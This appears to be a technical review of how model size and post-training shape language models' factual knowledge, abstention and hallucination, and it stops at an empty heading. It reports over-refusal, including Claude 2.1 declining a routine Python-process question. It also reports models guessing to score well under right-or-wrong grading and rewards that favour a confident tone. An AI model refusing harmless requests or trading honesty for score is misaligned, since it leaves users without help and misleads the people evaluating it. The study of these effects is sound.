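# How scale and human-feedback training affect what language models know and how cautious they are

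## What is measured: knowledge, abstention and refusal

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When someone asks a chatbot for a fact, it can fail by stating something false or by declining to answer. Neither failure alone shows whether the model has stored the fact, because a model can guess at something it never stored and can decline to state something it did store. Researchers usually attribute what a model knows to its size and the text it first learned from. They attribute its readiness to answer to later training, of which reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known part. Testing that division requires measuring knowledge and willingness to answer separately.

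### Pretraining and scale

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust a network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts each next token well in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example from Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B. Given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model continues with George W. Bush, moves on to the governor of Florida and ends with stray calendar entries. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, gives Bush's name and dates in office and stops. Both models contain the fact, but the later training changed how it is presented.

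"Scale" can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training text, or the compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. These often grow together but don't have to, so which of two models is larger can depend on the measure. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) gives the figures for several model families. BLOOM-176b has 176 billion parameters and was trained on 366 billion tokens, while LLaMA-65b has 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used almost the same compute, about 5.8 × 10²³ and 5.5 × 10²³ operations respectively.

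Parameter counts have become ambiguous because many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small part of the network processes each token. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, its Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time, and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. Kimi K3, the largest open-weight release as of July 2026 according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates 104 billion. The total count seems to be a better guide than the active count to how many facts a model stores, as Li (2026) found in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*.

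### Post-training, and what people mean by "RLHF"

Post-training is all training after pretraining. Lambert divides it into three kinds, which usually come in this order:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) rewards the model for reproducing, token by token, the written answers to a set of example prompts.
- Preference training rewards whole answers that people prefer to other answers. In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model to human comparisons and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the preferred and rejected answers directly.
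- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program can confirm, such as the solution to a mathematics problem.

The way training data is divided between stages has changed a good deal. In Lambert's round figures, OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe used about 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), 100,000 prompts for the reward model and another 100,000 for reinforcement learning. Two years later, Tülu 3 used about a million SFT examples, a million preference pairs and 10,000 prompts for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

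The order of training stages also varies, so "after RLHF" does not mean the same point in every model's training. DeepSeek trains separate copies of its base model with SFT and reinforcement learning, one for each field such as mathematics or coding, and then trains a single model to imitate them. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models in which three sizes went through SFT after reinforcement learning. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a recipe with eight stages.

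Many papers nevertheless write "RLHF" for the whole of post-training. The habit dates from early 2023, when, as Lambert recalls, RLHF took up much of the field's interest. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a forecasting study, labels one of its quantities "RLHF" and explains in an appendix that the label is shorthand. It compares Meta's base models with its finished ones, so the quantity combines RLHF with instruction tuning, safety filtering and formatting. Meta releases no checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from the stages in between. Zhou and colleagues use the more careful term "shaped-up" models, but it covers a very mixed group. Their shaped-up LLaMA models went through RLHF, while their BLOOM models were only fine-tuned on many tasks, without human feedback, so RLHF alone can hardly explain a pattern that appears in both families.

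Most released models do not allow a finer separation. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not offer base versions of those models, and many open-weight developers publish only the base model and the finished one. A few projects release a checkpoint from every stage, including Tülu 3 and those documented in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026). In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) uses such releases to track invented references from the base model to the final stage.

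Each stage starts from the previous checkpoint and uses its own data, so comparing the SFT and DPO checkpoints shows only what DPO with that data added to that SFT model, not what DPO does in general. *Represented but misread* (2026) includes an unusual control, a version of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3 trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, with no SFT.

### Knowledge coverage

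Knowledge coverage is the share of a defined set of facts that a model can state without looking them up. Chatbots now often search the web, and a right answer copied from a search result does not show what the model has stored. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is therefore designed to test models without search or other tools.

The choice of facts matters just as much. Li sorted 1,400 questions into seven tiers of obscurity. The easiest concern things that countless web pages mention. The hardest concern long-tail facts, which appear rarely in the training text, such as the research field of a computer scientist with only a few dozen citations. A model may cover nearly all of the first tier and almost none of the last. Test designers also pick questions for difficulty. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes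 SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of 4,326 short factual questions. Question writers tried each question on four OpenAI models and kept it only if at least one got it wrong. Haas and colleagues later counted 119 questions in the set about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. Scores on such a test are useful for comparing models but are poor estimates of how much of the world's knowledge a model holds.

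Coverage has to be inferred from a model's answers. Declining a question it could have answered lowers a model's measured score. Li therefore treats the results of heavily safety-tuned models as lower bounds, since refusals can hide tens of percentage points of knowledge. Lucky guesses raise the score: a model that knows nothing will get about a quarter of four-option multiple-choice questions right. Short free-form answers are harder to guess, though a model can still guess correctly on a yes-or-no question or by naming a plausible decade.

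### Abstention, refusal and hedging

Abstention means declining to give a definite answer because the model does not know it or because the question has none. In an example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), an owner whose dog was prescribed 5 mg/kg of prednisone asks how much to give her. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has not mentioned, so a good response is to ask for it. The benchmark also covers questions with false premises, questions about events after the training data ends, matters of personal opinion, requests with unclear intent, and unsolved problems.

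Refusal means declining because of a safety or content policy. Lambert recounts that in 2023 a user asked Claude 2.1 how to kill all Python processes on an Ubuntu server, a routine task. The model apologized and said it should not give advice on harming processes. The command is elementary, so the model very likely knew it. This was also an over-refusal, because the request was harmless. A justified refusal, such as declining to help with a weapon, is equally poor evidence about what a model knows.

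Hedging means giving an answer while expressing doubt about it. Wei and colleagues use the example of asking which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the men's 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. A model that names Weghorst and adds that it is not sure has hedged, but its answer can still be checked.

The literature uses these terms differently. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as any refusal to answer, including refusals on grounds of harm. Kirichenko and colleagues exclude policy refusals but include responses that express uncertainty or caveats without answering directly, so their definition can cover some of what others call hedging.

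Zhou and colleagues use the widest category, "avoidance", which covers every response that is neither right nor wrong, including off-topic text. A base model may follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with one about the capital of Germany, because lists of questions are common on the web. That response counts as avoidance even though it is not cautious. If a chat model shows less avoidance than its base model, part of the difference may be only because the chat model has learned to answer questions.

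### Scoring the answers

Recent tests of factual knowledge mostly sort responses into correct, wrong and declined, usually using a second language model as the grader. On the World Cup question, "Virgil van Dijk" is wrong and "I don't know" is declined. Hedged answers have no separate category. Under the grading instructions printed in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), hedging doesn't change whether an answer is graded correct or wrong, so a model that learned to express doubt about its false answers would not score higher.

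Graders also have trouble telling a hedge from an abstention. Haas and colleagues ran the SimpleQA grader ten times on each response and examined the responses where its verdicts varied most. In one case, the question was how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department, and the reference answer was seven. The model replied that the show gives no exact figure but that it was a very long time, and the grader was inconsistent about whether this counted as an attempt.

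Three measures follow from the sorting. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, give formulas for all of them:

- Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that are not correct. It shows how often the model states something false when it fails to state the truth.
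- The net score is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, per 100 questions.

Their test has a fourth grade, "partially correct", for an answer such as 25 when the correct answer is 24.8. Such an answer neither adds to nor subtracts from the model's net score.

An example shows how far these measures can diverge. Suppose a model faces 100 answerable questions. Its probability of answering correctly is 0.95 on 40 of them, 0.6 on 20, 0.3 on another 20 and 0.05 on the last 20, and it can judge these probabilities accurately. If it always answers, it will get 38 + 12 + 6 + 1 = 57 right on average. It could instead answer only when its probability of being right is above 0.5, or only when it is above 0.75.

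| The model answers | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always | 57 | 43 | 0 | 14 | 100% |
| above 0.5 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 20% |
| above 0.75 | 38 | 2 | 60 | 36 | about 3% |

The knowledge is the same in every row. Judged only by accuracy, the most cautious version would seem to know a third less than the version that always answers, while its hallucination rate alone might make it seem far better informed. Accuracy depends on both knowledge and willingness to answer, so a fair comparison of two models also needs at least the number of wrong answers or of declined questions.

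The prompt can also move a model from one row to another without any training. Jackson and colleagues tell every model to answer only if it is confident, and the same model may be much less cautious in a test without that instruction.

The middle row has the highest net score because a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, so any answer with a better than even chance of being right is worth giving. The size of the penalty is a choice, and Wei and colleagues suggest a general version that subtracts p points for each wrong answer. With p = 3, the three rows score −72, 20 and 32, and the most cautious version wins. SimpleQA's own summary figure, the F-score, combines accuracy with the share of attempted questions that the model gets right. The rows' F-scores are about 57, 63 and 54, so the model that always guesses scores higher than the most cautious one. Wei and colleagues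 warn that guessing can raise the F-score.

Unanswerable questions need different measures. Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Abstention precision is the share of the model's abstentions that are on unanswerable questions. A model that abstains on every question has perfect recall but poor precision.

Suppose a test has 20 unanswerable questions and 80 answerable ones. A model abstains on 15 of the unanswerable questions and 10 of the answerable ones, and it gets 25 of the other answerable ones wrong. Its abstention precision is 60%, because 15 of its 25 abstentions were on unanswerable questions. Its recall is 75%, because it abstained on 15 of the 20 unanswerable questions. The survey by Wen and colleagues uses a stricter formula for recall that also counts each wrong answer to an answerable question as a missed abstention, which lowers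 the model's recall to 15 out of 45, or 33%. The survey also uses "coverage" for the share of questions a model answers, rightly or wrongly. This measures willingness to answer and is separate from knowledge coverage.

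## Theory: storage limits, unavoidable errors and the incentive to guess

Theory gives some support to the idea that pretraining supplies a model's facts and later training sets how readily the model states them. Limited storage explains why larger models should know more. A statistical argument explains why a base model must make up some answers, and simple arithmetic about how answers are scored explains why later training may not stop this. The mathematics of RLHF shows how a reward can change what a model says while leaving its stored knowledge the same.

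### Facts take up space

The number of bits needed to store a fact depends on how many values it could have. A birthday is one of 365 days, ignoring leap years, so it takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. Li allows about 9 bits for the year an institution was founded, because a plausible range of 1500 to 2025 contains roughly 500 candidates, which cannot be narrowed using general knowledge.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) count the bits needed to store whole collections of invented biographies. They treat a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as (Anya Forger, birthday, 10/2/1996). If a million people have six attributes each, and every attribute has 300 equally likely values, storing each person's values takes 1,000,000 × 6 × log₂ 300, or about 49 million bits in total. The lists of names and possible values take some more.

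A network that can store c bits per parameter needs at least F × b / c parameters to hold F facts of b bits each. Allen-Zhu and Li measured c at about 2 in controlled experiments. At that capacity, a billion founding years at 9 bits each would fill about 4.5 billion parameters.

This is a minimum, and it applies only to facts that a model cannot work out from other facts. A network with enough room may still fail to learn something that its training text mentions too rarely. Li divides a network's parameters into those that store facts, those that carry out procedures such as reasoning, and those that handle language. Li argues that better training methods can shrink the share needed for reasoning and language, but not the share needed for facts. If so, a small new model could match a large old one at mathematics while storing fewer dates. Needing fewer parameters for reasoning and language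 would still free some room for facts, so the argument does not determine how many facts a network of a given size holds.

Which facts a model stores depends largely on how often the training text mentions them. Mentions roughly follow a power law, so a few facts come up constantly and most rarely do. Li reasons that a model stores facts down to some level of rarity, which depends on its size, and concludes that accuracy should grow with the logarithm of the parameter count. Li does not derive this last step, and it holds only for some ways of measuring coverage. Suppose there are a billion facts, the number of times each is mentioned is proportional to 1/rank, and a model stores the most-mentioned facts until it runs out of room.

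| Facts the model has room for | Share of all facts | Share of all mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% | 68% |
| 10 million | 1% | 78% |
| 100 million | 10% | 89% |

The number of stored facts grows in proportion to model size. If each fact is weighted by its mentions, coverage instead grows logarithmically, by about 11 points for every tenfold increase in size. A test with the same number of questions from each tenfold band of rarity would also show logarithmic growth, because each tenfold increase in size lets the model answer one more band. Li's test has a similar design, with 200 questions in each of seven tiers of obscurity, so the straight line it produces partly reflects how Li chose the questions. The line also depends on the power law, because coverage weighted by mentions would level off if mentions fell much faster than 1/rank.

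Limited storage may cause a model to make false statements as well as leave gaps in its knowledge. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) study an idealized model that must distinguish facts from non-facts when only a tiny fraction of plausible claims are true. They compare this task to that of a Bloom filter, a data structure that records which items belong to a set and saves memory by wrongly accepting a few that don't. They prove that when memory is limited, the most efficient strategy is to give some false claims high confidence rather than abstain or forget. This holds even with perfect data and optimal training.

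### Why a base model must make some things up

The best-known argument about false statements does not depend on storage limits. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that a base model that fits its training text well will state falsehoods even if that text contains none. The proof needs the condition about fit because a model can avoid errors by always outputting "I don't know" or by only reciting error-free training text. Both kinds of model do poorly at the goal of pretraining, which is to match the probabilities of text in general.

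The proof turns the language model into a classifier that sorts true statements from false ones:

1. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that it gives to statements in E.
2. Make a test set. Half of it comes from the same source as the training text, and the other half is a random selection from E. Accept a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Call the classifier's rate of mistakes err_iiv, for "is it valid".
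3. A false statement that the classifier accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test set, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|. It therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.
4. The true statements that the classifier rejects all have low probability under the model, at most |V|/|E| in total. If the model gives low-scoring statements as much probability overall as the training source does, the remainder has to fall on errors.

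Together these steps give

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the difference between the model and the training source in the total probability of the statements that the classifier accepts. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small. If it were not close to zero, scaling all those probabilities up or down together would improve the model's fit to the text, so training would still have an easy improvement to make.

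If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, a model with no information about it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the classifier's threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies half of the test set. With δ at zero, the lower bound on the error rate is 363/364. The true rate is 364/365, and both round to 99.7%.

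Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such gaps are with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many of the birds in a survey belong to species seen only once, there are probably many species that the surveyors have not seen. The share of sightings that are of these species estimates the chance that the next bird will be a new species. Similarly, the share of training examples that concern a fact that appears only once estimates how often a question will concern a fact missing from the training text.

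The resulting theorem covers a simplified world in which each question has one right answer, picked at random, and the training text sometimes responds with "I don't know" instead. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − δ

where s is the share of training examples that are one-off facts, m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and n is the number of training examples. Kalai and colleagues summarize it with an example: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That figure needs a great deal of data. With a million examples and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum is only about 8%, and with a billion it is about 19%. They also construct a well-fitting model whose error rate is barely above s, so for large n the bound can hardly be improved.

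The one-off facts serve to estimate how many other facts are missing from the training text. The model need not get the one-off facts themselves wrong, since a network with enough room could store each of them. Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had proved an earlier form of the bound that left out prompts and admissions of ignorance. The version that includes them shows that adding "I don't know" to the training text does not eliminate these errors. A model that fits the text well will admit ignorance about as often as such admissions appear in the text, and otherwise it will give a date whether or not it knows the right one.

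The bound does not depend on the number of parameters, so it is the same for a larger network trained on the same text. More text helps if it repeats facts that were rare before. Country capitals appear in the text constantly, and models seldom get them wrong. Invented references to books and articles are harder to explain, because most real references appear in several places. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version published in *Nature*, suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Limited capacity could be part of the reason.

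Kalai and colleagues argue that false statements are inevitable only in base models, though some researchers conclude that they are inevitable in any language model. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise outputs "I don't know" would never hallucinate. By their theorem, such a program must have a large δ, which means only that it fits the training text poorly. A finished chatbot can also depart from the text's probabilities while its stated confidence still matches how often it is right.

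Giving up the fit to the text may not be enough to prevent false statements, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keep the framework of Kalai and Vempala but replace the condition about fit with a simpler one, the probability that a model produces statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. A model that innovates will, with high probability, also state falsehoods, and more training data alone does not prevent this. The result assumes that all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true. This is a strong assumption because it excludes inference. For example, someone who has read two people's birth dates can say who is older, even if no text mentions it. The assumption is reasonable for arbitrary facts. A model can still avoid the errors by declining to answer, since its training data can contain the sentence "I don't know".

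A separate argument uses a standard proof technique from computability theory to show that any computable model must fail on some questions out of an infinite set. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts this but proves that, with enough good data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of meeting such a question can be made arbitrarily small. The proof does not show that anyone could collect that much data, but it does imply that the false statements people meet in practice come from the data or the algorithm rather than from a law of computation.

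### When guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to decline where it would otherwise invent an answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models works against this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. A model with probability p of being right can expect

p − k(1 − p)

points from answering. This is above zero when p(1 + k) > k, so answering pays only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of 1 the threshold is 50%, with 3 it is 75% and with 9 it is 90%. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) With no penalty the threshold is zero, and any guess with some chance of being right beats declining.

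Most influential tests have no penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten, including the programming test SWE-bench and the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate responses to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing factual errors.

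In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, first with the questions alone and then with an added instruction to guess because only correct answers earn credit.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
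| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini has higher accuracy but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini has the higher accuracy, so it knows slightly more. Guessing raised its share of correct answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right. Under any of the penalties above, declining those questions was the better choice.

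They also tested whether accuracy scores discourage developers from reducing errors. In February 2026 they had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, but its average score with a one-point penalty for wrong answers rose from 0.43 to 0.52. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern. A developer who ranked methods by accuracy would reject this one. When the prompt stated how the test would score answers, a version of the method raised all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero. Stating the penalty alone did not make the models cautious enough. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than if they had declined every question. To follow the threshold rule, a model also needs a good estimate of p.

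The claim that test scoring affects training is less well supported. Kalai and colleagues plausibly argue that developers choose data, methods and models by their headline scores, but they do not measure how much guessing this causes. Naboulsi notes that they name two causes, a model's inability to retrieve the fact and its reward for not abstaining, without separating them in an experiment. The argument is also not specific to RLHF. Some forms of RLVR apply right-or-wrong grading directly, while the result of RLHF depends on what people prefer. The 2025 paper cites evidence that RLHF has reduced some errors, such as repeating conspiracy theories.

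In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the emphasis on incentives altogether. They argue that a transformer, the network design behind most language models, must always produce some continuation and contains no representation of what it does and does not know. If so, rewarding caution could not teach a model when to decline. As evidence, they cite their own experiments, in which an outside program called a "Licensing Oracle" prevented every false answer by checking each claim against a structured store of facts and forcing the model to decline if the claim failed.

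Ackermann and Emanuilov's argument about continuations is weak, because "I don't know" is also a continuation, and they accept that a model can learn it as a pattern. Only experiments can settle whether the model gives that answer to the right questions. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' answers and internal activity helped predict whether the answers were right. The oracle's success shows that outside checking works where the store of facts is good enough, but not that it is the only approach that can work. Ackermann and Emanuilov also overstate the position they attack. Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of false statements to pretraining, and use incentives to explain why those statements persist.

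### What the RLHF objective does to an answer

The threshold rule assumes that a model is free to choose whichever response scores best. RLHF usually restricts it by adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model, partly to keep the text fluent. For a given prompt, let p0(y) be the starting model's probability of giving response y, π(y) the trained model's probability and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximize the average, over the trained model's own responses, of

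r(y) − β log(π(y)/p0(y))

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

The best possible π has a simple form. Define

p*(y) = p0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it turns the objective into β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and p*. The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the optimum is π = p*. In other words, ideal RLHF multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales the results.

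Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly with probability 0.30, answers it wrongly with probability 0.65 and declines with probability 0.05, and that β is 0.5. A reward of 1 then multiplies a response's probability by e², or about 7.4, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

| Responses that earn a reward of 1 | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (the starting model) | 30% | 65% | 5% |
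| any confident answer | 31.4% | 67.9% | 0.7% |
| declining | 22.7% | 49.3% | 28.0% |
| correct answers only | 76.0% | 22.3% | 1.7% |

Rewarding confidence nearly eliminates declining to answer and raises accuracy by just over one percentage point. Rewarding declining removes about a quarter of the model's correct answers. In both cases the model still gives 30 right answers for every 65 wrong ones, so by that measure its knowledge has not changed. The ratio stays the same because the reward did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

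The last row differs from the others because its reward depends on whether the answer is correct. This reward raises accuracy on this question to 76%, but only because whoever set it already knew the answer. The model declines to answer less often, 1.7% of the time instead of 5%, even though declining gets the same reward as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues expect this effect from right-or-wrong grading. If the starting model gives a response zero probability, that probability stays at zero under any reward.

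The value of β can matter as much as the reward. In this hypothetical example, the reward model cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, so it gives every confident answer the average score that confident answers would earn with a penalty of 1 for errors. Confident answers are right 30 times out of 95, or 32% of the time, so that average is about −0.37. By the threshold rule, the language model should always decline. With β at 0.5, however, the optimal model declines only 10% of the time, because the KL penalty keeps it close to where it started. With β at 0.1, it declines 68% of the time.

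The ratio of right to wrong answers stays fixed only within a single question. Suppose the starting model declines 1% of the time on a question about a celebrity and 10% of the time on one about an obscure person. A reward of 1 for declining, with β again at 0.5, raises these rates to 7% and 45%. The model now declines mostly where it knows less, so a larger share of its remaining answers will be right. A reward that is the same for every question can therefore make caution more selective if the starting model already declines slightly more often where it knows less.

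The formula describes an ideal that real training only approaches. It treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them. Rewarding "I don't know" on one question can therefore make the model decline others, including some it could have answered, and the formula does not predict how far this generalizes. Training also works from a limited number of sampled responses. If a model declines 5% of the time, about two in three batches of eight responses will contain no example of declining to reward.

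Reward models also make errors, and the formula applies to the actual reward, even where it differs from what the designers intended. If human raters cannot check an answer and tend to prefer a confident tone, a reward model trained on their choices may add 0.5 to the reward for that tone. With β at 0.5, this multiplies the odds of a confident answer by about 2.7, whether or not the answer is true.

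### Predictions that evidence can test

The arguments lead to different expectations about size and training:

- If storage is the limit, coverage of long-tail facts should rise with the total number of parameters, and better training methods should help much less with names and dates than with reasoning. A small model that matched far larger ones on obscure facts, without looking them up, would count against this.
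- If Kalai and colleagues are right about pretraining, a base model's errors on arbitrary facts should increase with the share of facts that appear only once in its training text. Researchers can check this by writing the text themselves.
- If scoring drives guessing, training with a right-or-wrong reward should make models decline less, and a penalty for errors or credit for declining should make them decline more.
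- If RLHF mostly reweights responses that the starting model could already give, a reward that ignores truth should change how often a model declines and do little to its ratio of right to wrong answers on any one question. An improvement in that ratio on questions outside the training set would mean that the model had learned something more general about preferring true answers.
- If post-training has only hidden a fact, a prompt that asks for a best guess should often bring it back, as it seems to have done for some of the questions GPT-5-mini declined. If the base model never stored the fact, such a prompt should produce correct answers no more often than chance.

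## Controlled pretraining experiments on size and stored facts

Released models are a poor test of how size affects knowledge because developers seldom publish the training text and often train larger models on more of it. Several groups have therefore trained their own models on text whose facts they knew, changing only the model's size or the number of times each fact appeared. Nearly all of these experiments ask base models to complete statements, without training or instructing them to decline, so the results reflect knowledge rather than caution.

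### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li gave each of their invented people a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city. A program picks the values at random and writes them in six sentences, such as "She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ." It has 50 templates for each sentence and shuffles the sentences, so the same paragraph almost never appears twice. Apart from the name, each person's details contain 47.6 bits of information. The working city adds none, because the employer determines it.

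Allen-Zhu and Li calculate the number of stored bits from the probability that a model gives to the correct value. Picking one of 300 universities takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. A model that gives the right university a probability of 1/300 has learned nothing about it. At a probability of 1/2 it is one bit short, so it has learned 7.2 bits, and at a probability of 1 it has learned all 8.2. Allen-Zhu and Li add up these amounts for every person, treat the names in a similar way, and divide the total by the number of parameters. They leave out the other words in the sentences, which contain no facts. They also prove that, apart from small terms, no network with less information in its parameters than this total could do as well on average over randomly generated sets of people.

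Models of 1 million to 500 million parameters were trained on facts about 10,000 to 10 million people, with each fact shown 1,000 times. Peak storage was consistently about 2 bits per parameter, and no model exceeded 2.3. Models learned nearly all the facts when they had at least one parameter for every 1.8 bits of information. Depth and width made little difference. With only 100 exposures per fact, peak storage fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

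A mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters for each token, but its capacity per parameter, counting all parameters, was only 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary model. This agrees with Li's finding about total parameter counts. Rounding the trained parameters from 16 bits to 8 had no noticeable effect on capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

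By this measure, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. The calculation assumes that the model sees every fact about 1,000 times in training and that no other text takes up capacity.

### Why another estimate is 3.6 bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings instead of facts. Each string has 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict the next token better than chance only if it has memorized the string. The amount stored is 704 bits minus the length of the shortest code for the string under the model's probabilities.

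As the number of strings grew, the total information stored rose and then levelled off, at around 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter for models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters. One model with 6.9 million parameters held about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete strings. Training at 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Morris and colleagues' figure is closer to a limit on raw storage, while 2 bits is an estimate for facts that a model can state. In their experiment, a model has to reproduce each random string in one fixed form, as the continuation of its own beginning. A model trained on biographies has to give a fact after a name in any of dozens of wordings, and it also needs parameters for the language of the biographies. The amount of training differed too. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps with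 2,048 strings in each, enough to show each of 36,000 strings about 57,000 times. Neither figure is a strict maximum, because training may not find the best use of the parameters.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data measurement with a different task, memorizing random labels, and got a much lower figure.

| What the models memorized | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
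| Random token strings | 3.5–3.6 |
| Biographies, 1,000 exposures | about 2 |
| Biographies, 100 exposures | about 1 |
| Random labels | about 0.8 |

Capacity grew roughly in proportion to model size in every case, but the number of bits stored per parameter depends on the material and the training. The range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter that Li takes from the two best-known estimates is therefore too high for facts that appear only 100 times in training.

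### Real facts, repeated and reversed

In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) found the same proportionality with real facts, at about the same time as Allen-Zhu and Li. They used a commercial table of 10 million companies, with details such as founding date, legal representative and longitude. They defined a model's capacity as the largest set of facts from which it could reproduce at least 95% exactly. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary, correctly predicted the capacity of a model eight times larger. Models learned almost nothing in fewer than about 35 passes through the facts, and gains levelled off at around 1,000 passes.

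Extrapolating from a similar test, Lu and colleagues estimated that a model would need a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorize all 15 billion facts in Wikidata, a public database. They considered this almost implausible. Kimi K3 now exceeds that size, with 2.8 trillion parameters, although it is a mixture-of-experts model and the estimate is for ordinary ones. Showing a model every obscure fact 100 times is still harder than making it large enough.

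They also found that facts that follow from one another can take up space in a model twice. When a model had to give a company's registration number from its name and the name from the number, it did about as badly as when the two directions concerned different companies. The same happened with the longitudes of two companies and the difference between them. Models saved space on closely related details of one company, such as its type and the code for that type.

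A later experiment supports the finding about duplicated facts. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026), a model with 35 million parameters reached 83.8% accuracy on 15,000 invented people when it trained on biographies alone. Accuracy fell to 18.8% when the training text also presented the same facts as questions and answers. However, Allen-Zhu and Li found that only rewording the sentences left capacity unchanged or slightly improved it.

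### How often a fact must appear

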